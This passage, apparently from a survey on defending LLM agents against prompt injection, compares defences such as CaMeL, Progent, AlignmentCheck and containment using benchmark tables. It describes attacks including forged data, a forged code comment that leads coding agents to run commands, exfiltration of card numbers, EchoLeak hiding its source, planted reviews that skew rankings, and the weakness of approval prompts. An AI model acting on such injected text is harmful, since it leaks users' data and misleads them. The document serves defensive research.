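| AlignmentCheck, a model that audits actions | 45.4 | The actions matched the user's request |
| IsolateGPT, a fixed plan | 40.7 | The plan stayed the same and only the data changed |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7 | The agent totalled a list that included a fake entry |
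| CaMeL without policies | 25.0 | The quarantined model extracted false values |
| CaMeL with policies | 23.1 | A bug removed the labels from extracted values |
| Progent | 22.2 | The policies didn't restrict the forged argument |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0.0 | None did |

The results in this table show whether out-of-band defences fail because of the principle, the policy or the implementation, which the June test left open. CaMeL with policies failed because of a programming error, which Choi and colleagues reported to its developers. Progent failed because of its policies. No attack succeeded against CaMeL in strict mode, which also labels whatever a decision depended on.

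*NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, shows how policies fall short. Across two agent models, its checks let through only three of the malicious actions that AgentDojo counts. Two of the three were the same forged calendar event, which got through with both models because the rule was weaker than the sentence it was meant to enforce. In the third, the agent sent the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which the policy didn't forbid. AgentDojo's count also missed payments that attackers diverted to people the user had paid before, and nine workspace cases in which the agent deleted things on an attacker's orders.

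Some failures do come from the principle. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) notes that four systems that track information flow left mostly the same few cases unsolved. The main one is a kind of banking task that FIDES also had difficulty with, in which the user tells the agent to make whatever payment a document specifies, and an attacker may have written the document.

Containment handles forged data better than most defences because it doesn't rely on the model to identify who wrote something. The mail server's software labels the email as a stranger's, and nothing in the body can change that label. The program would hold the merged code because it would reach everyone who installs the project, and the purchase because the order goes to a shop. But containment permits the command on the developer's computer if it only damages her own files, so she also needs a sandbox or a backup.

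Simpler fixes help in some cases. OpenAI's Atlas browser gives each button a random identifier, and the shopping attack failed there because the attacker couldn't guess the identifier. Stripping punctuation from untrusted text stopped most attacks, but it also damaged links and file paths that the agents needed. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack, but that his team had not heard of any fix.

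### How carefully people read approvals

Most of these products ask the user before they act, but this did little good. Claude in Chrome asked to click an element on the page without identifying which one. The coding agents showed their reasoning along with the command, but that reasoning relied on the forged comment, so the command looked like the maintainer's fix. A developer could find the substituted code by opening the proposed change herself, but she had given that job to the agent. Choi and colleagues infer all this from what the prompts display and did not test it on users.

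Asking a second model to decide when a person should review something didn't help either. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a human but gave the right reason for only one, so the reviewer would have looked for the wrong problem in the other 13.

User review also fails in ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on people's files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent acted without the user seeing a prompt, since some users had chosen to allow everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. It might show a short command that runs a script, but not what the script does. A few reports fall into both groups. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often an approval prevented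 harm.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with software practitioners, finds that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or rushed they are. An attacker benefits from all three factors, because a well-made injection produces a step that feels routine.

Even a careful reader can approve something harmful if the approval prompts come one at a time. Suppose an agent asks to copy a customer list into a project folder, and an hour later asks to share the folder with a supplier. Each request is reasonable on its own, but together they give the supplier the customer list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving single actions cannot catch such combinations. It recommends prompts that restate what the user originally wanted, apply to one exact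 action and describe the combined result.

A system that tracks labels could write prompts like that. Its code already has the call's recipients and a record of the sources that contributed to it, so the prompt could show that the folder contains the customer list and that the supplier has no permission to read it. The prompt shouldn't present the agent's explanation as fact, since an attacker may have shaped it.

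### Harm that stays inside the boundary

An attacker may want nothing more than to change the user's mind. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call the missing protection judgment integrity. Let $q$ be the user's request, $d$ the untrusted material the agent has to read, and $J(q,d)$ its verdict, such as a score or a ranking. Let $\delta$ be an addition to the material that would make no difference to a correct reasoner. Judgment integrity requires that for every such addition,

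$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

In one example, an agent reviews a scientific paper that claims leading experts regard it as the best work in its field, and the agent gives it a higher score as a result. The agent has made no improper tool calls and sent no data to the wrong place. Qu and colleagues judge that CaMeL fully protects both the choice of actions and the flow of data, but offers no protection against this kind of manipulation. Progent doesn't either, because it also checks only tool calls. Hiding the text from the model works against injected commands, but it isn't possible when the model needs that text as evidence for its judgment.

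Containment also doesn't stop planted text from skewing what an assistant tells its own user. If a seller plants text that skews a product ranking, the ranking appears only on the screen of the person who asked for it, so every check passes and the seller makes the sale. One planted review can influence 10,000 shoppers this way if each shopper's assistant reads it in an isolated session, without breaching any session's boundary.

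Qu and colleagues expect the objection that judgment integrity is too vague to use. They reply that naming the gap is worthwhile even though nobody can yet enforce judgment integrity, just as programmers define correctness for programs too large to verify. A narrower problem is that the definition covers only additions that *shouldn't* matter, such as boasting. A fake review claiming that a battery lasts 20 hours would also sway a correct reasoner who believed it, so an agent could satisfy the definition and still recommend the wrong product.

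Another reply is that users are adults, so a warning or a visible source is enough. Lynch and Harang take roughly this view when they recommend citations and user education for misinformation, though they don't measure how well these work. The reply is a good one for a single fact, because a worker who sees that a meeting time came from a stranger's email can open the email and check. It is much weaker for a ranking drawn from 40 reviews, because the user would have to read the reviews to check it. The list of sources also has to come from the program that supplied the text, not from the model. The EchoLeak email caused Copilot's model to leave the email out of its references, and a model that relied on forged data would name the wrong author.

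Users also act on what they read. The worker tells her team that the meeting is at three, or recommends the top-ranked supplier to her manager. Narisetty and colleagues note that checks on actions do nothing about misleading text, and they expect the problem to grow as people act on more of what agents write. Once the worker types the recommendation into an email herself, a system that tracks labels treats her as its author and no longer records that the stranger influenced it. Containment stops the software from spreading the attack, but the user can still pass it on to people who trust her.

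A person at least slows the spread of a bad recommendation, because she passes on one at a time and may notice that it is odd. An agent could send it to the whole company in a second. How often people notice is unknown, and the evidence on approvals gives little reason for optimism.

### What containment costs

The most visible drawback of containment is that agents complete fewer tasks. In Choi and colleagues' tests, strict CaMeL stopped every forged-data attack but completed only 36.5 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent for the unprotected agent.

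Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo understates this cost, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. The 60 tasks in AgentDyn all require this. In each, the agent must also follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The table shows results for agents running GPT-4o, except Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

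| Defence | Type | Tasks completed without attack, % | Attacks that succeeded, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3 | 37.8 |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text in the prompt | 55.0 | 27.6 |
| PIGuard | Detector | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Meta SecAlign | Trained model | 55.0 | 9.0 |
| DRIFT | Out-of-band | 30.0 | 0.8 |
| Progent | Out-of-band | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| CaMeL | Out-of-band | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Li and colleagues report results for CaMeL with four models, and it completed no tasks with any of them. CaMeL requires tasks to be planned in advance, and these can't be. Progent did somewhat better with other models, reaching a completion rate of 25 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

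These figures make containment look more restrictive than it is. They come from systems that fix the plan or the permitted tools based on the user's request, whereas containment would let an agent read a stranger's page and then change its plan, as long as the effects reached only the user. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask scored badly, but a deployed system could ask. However, many of the tasks involve shopping, email or changes to GitHub repositories, where containment would have to hold back the final step.

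Some defences block attacks in such tests partly by limiting what the agent can do. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. At one extreme, the user specifies everything, such as a new address to put on file. At the other, she leaves the action itself open, for example by telling the agent to do everything on a list on a web page. Against PIGuard, attacks succeeded in 17.3 per cent of the fully specified cases and 54.2 per cent of the cases that left the action open. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the success rate at or below 11 per cent in every group. But for many of the open tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read data, so the agent couldn't have carried out the user's list either.

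Out-of-band defences also use more computing. Narisetty and colleagues measured about 15 times as many model calls per task with Progent, which uses a model to write the policy and update it after tool calls. The agent has to wait for at least some of these calls, since a policy must exist before a program can enforce it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares two designs for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A version of CaMeL added 1.88 times the unprotected agent's tokens. A version of FIDES added 29.6 times, because it resent the full history to the planner at every step. Comparing a recipient with a list of permitted readers takes almost no computing, and the large difference between the two versions suggests that much of the added computing comes from how the defence is designed.

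### Work that has to affect other people

The burden of containment is hardest to reduce in jobs whose whole purpose is to affect others. An agent that answers customers has to read strangers' messages and reply to them. An agent that maintains software reads strangers' contributions and merges some of them. If a person approves every reply and merge, the company saves less labour than it hoped and the reviewer gets tired. The alternative is to let the agent act without approval and trust a trained model or a filter to stop most attacks.

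Li and colleagues lean towards training the model to resist injection, which they call "more pragmatic" than the other approaches. They base this on Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, which finished 55 per cent of the tasks and let through 9 per cent of the attacks. Newer models may do better still. Ma and colleagues found that the fixed attack worked on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3 per cent of the time.

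However, Li and colleagues used a fixed attack, and acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models. Nasr and colleagues beat Meta SecAlign 96 per cent of the time on AgentDojo. They still consider detectors worth having, because detectors are easy to install and block unsophisticated attackers, but only as one part of a defence.

Narisetty and colleagues argue against relying on such defences. They cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If each attempt independently had a 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rate would be about 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred. The real figures are lower, probably because some targets resist every attempt, but they are still far too high for a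 mailbox that anyone can write to. David C reaches a similar conclusion in his advice for the NCSC, which is to keep language models out of systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The two jobs differ in who receives the output. A customer who writes to a support agent also receives the reply. If the agent reads only that customer's messages and records, and starts each conversation with an empty context, the company can treat the customer as the prompting user. The output of an injection then goes only to the customer who wrote it, so other customers are safe even if the model has no resistance to injection. The company is still exposed, because the agent might promise a refund or say something embarrassing in its name. A program can limit the financial loss, for instance by capping refunds and allowing one per order. A probabilistic defence is reasonable for the remaining risk,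 because the worst outcome is small and known in advance.

Merged code has no such natural boundary, since one successful attack reaches everyone who installs the software and may be impossible to recall. An attacker can also submit a hundred contributions. A failure rate of 9 per cent, or even 1 per cent, is therefore too high for the agent to replace a reviewer. The agent can still test each contribution, explain it and suggest corrections on a separate branch, as long as someone who has read the actual code approves the merge.
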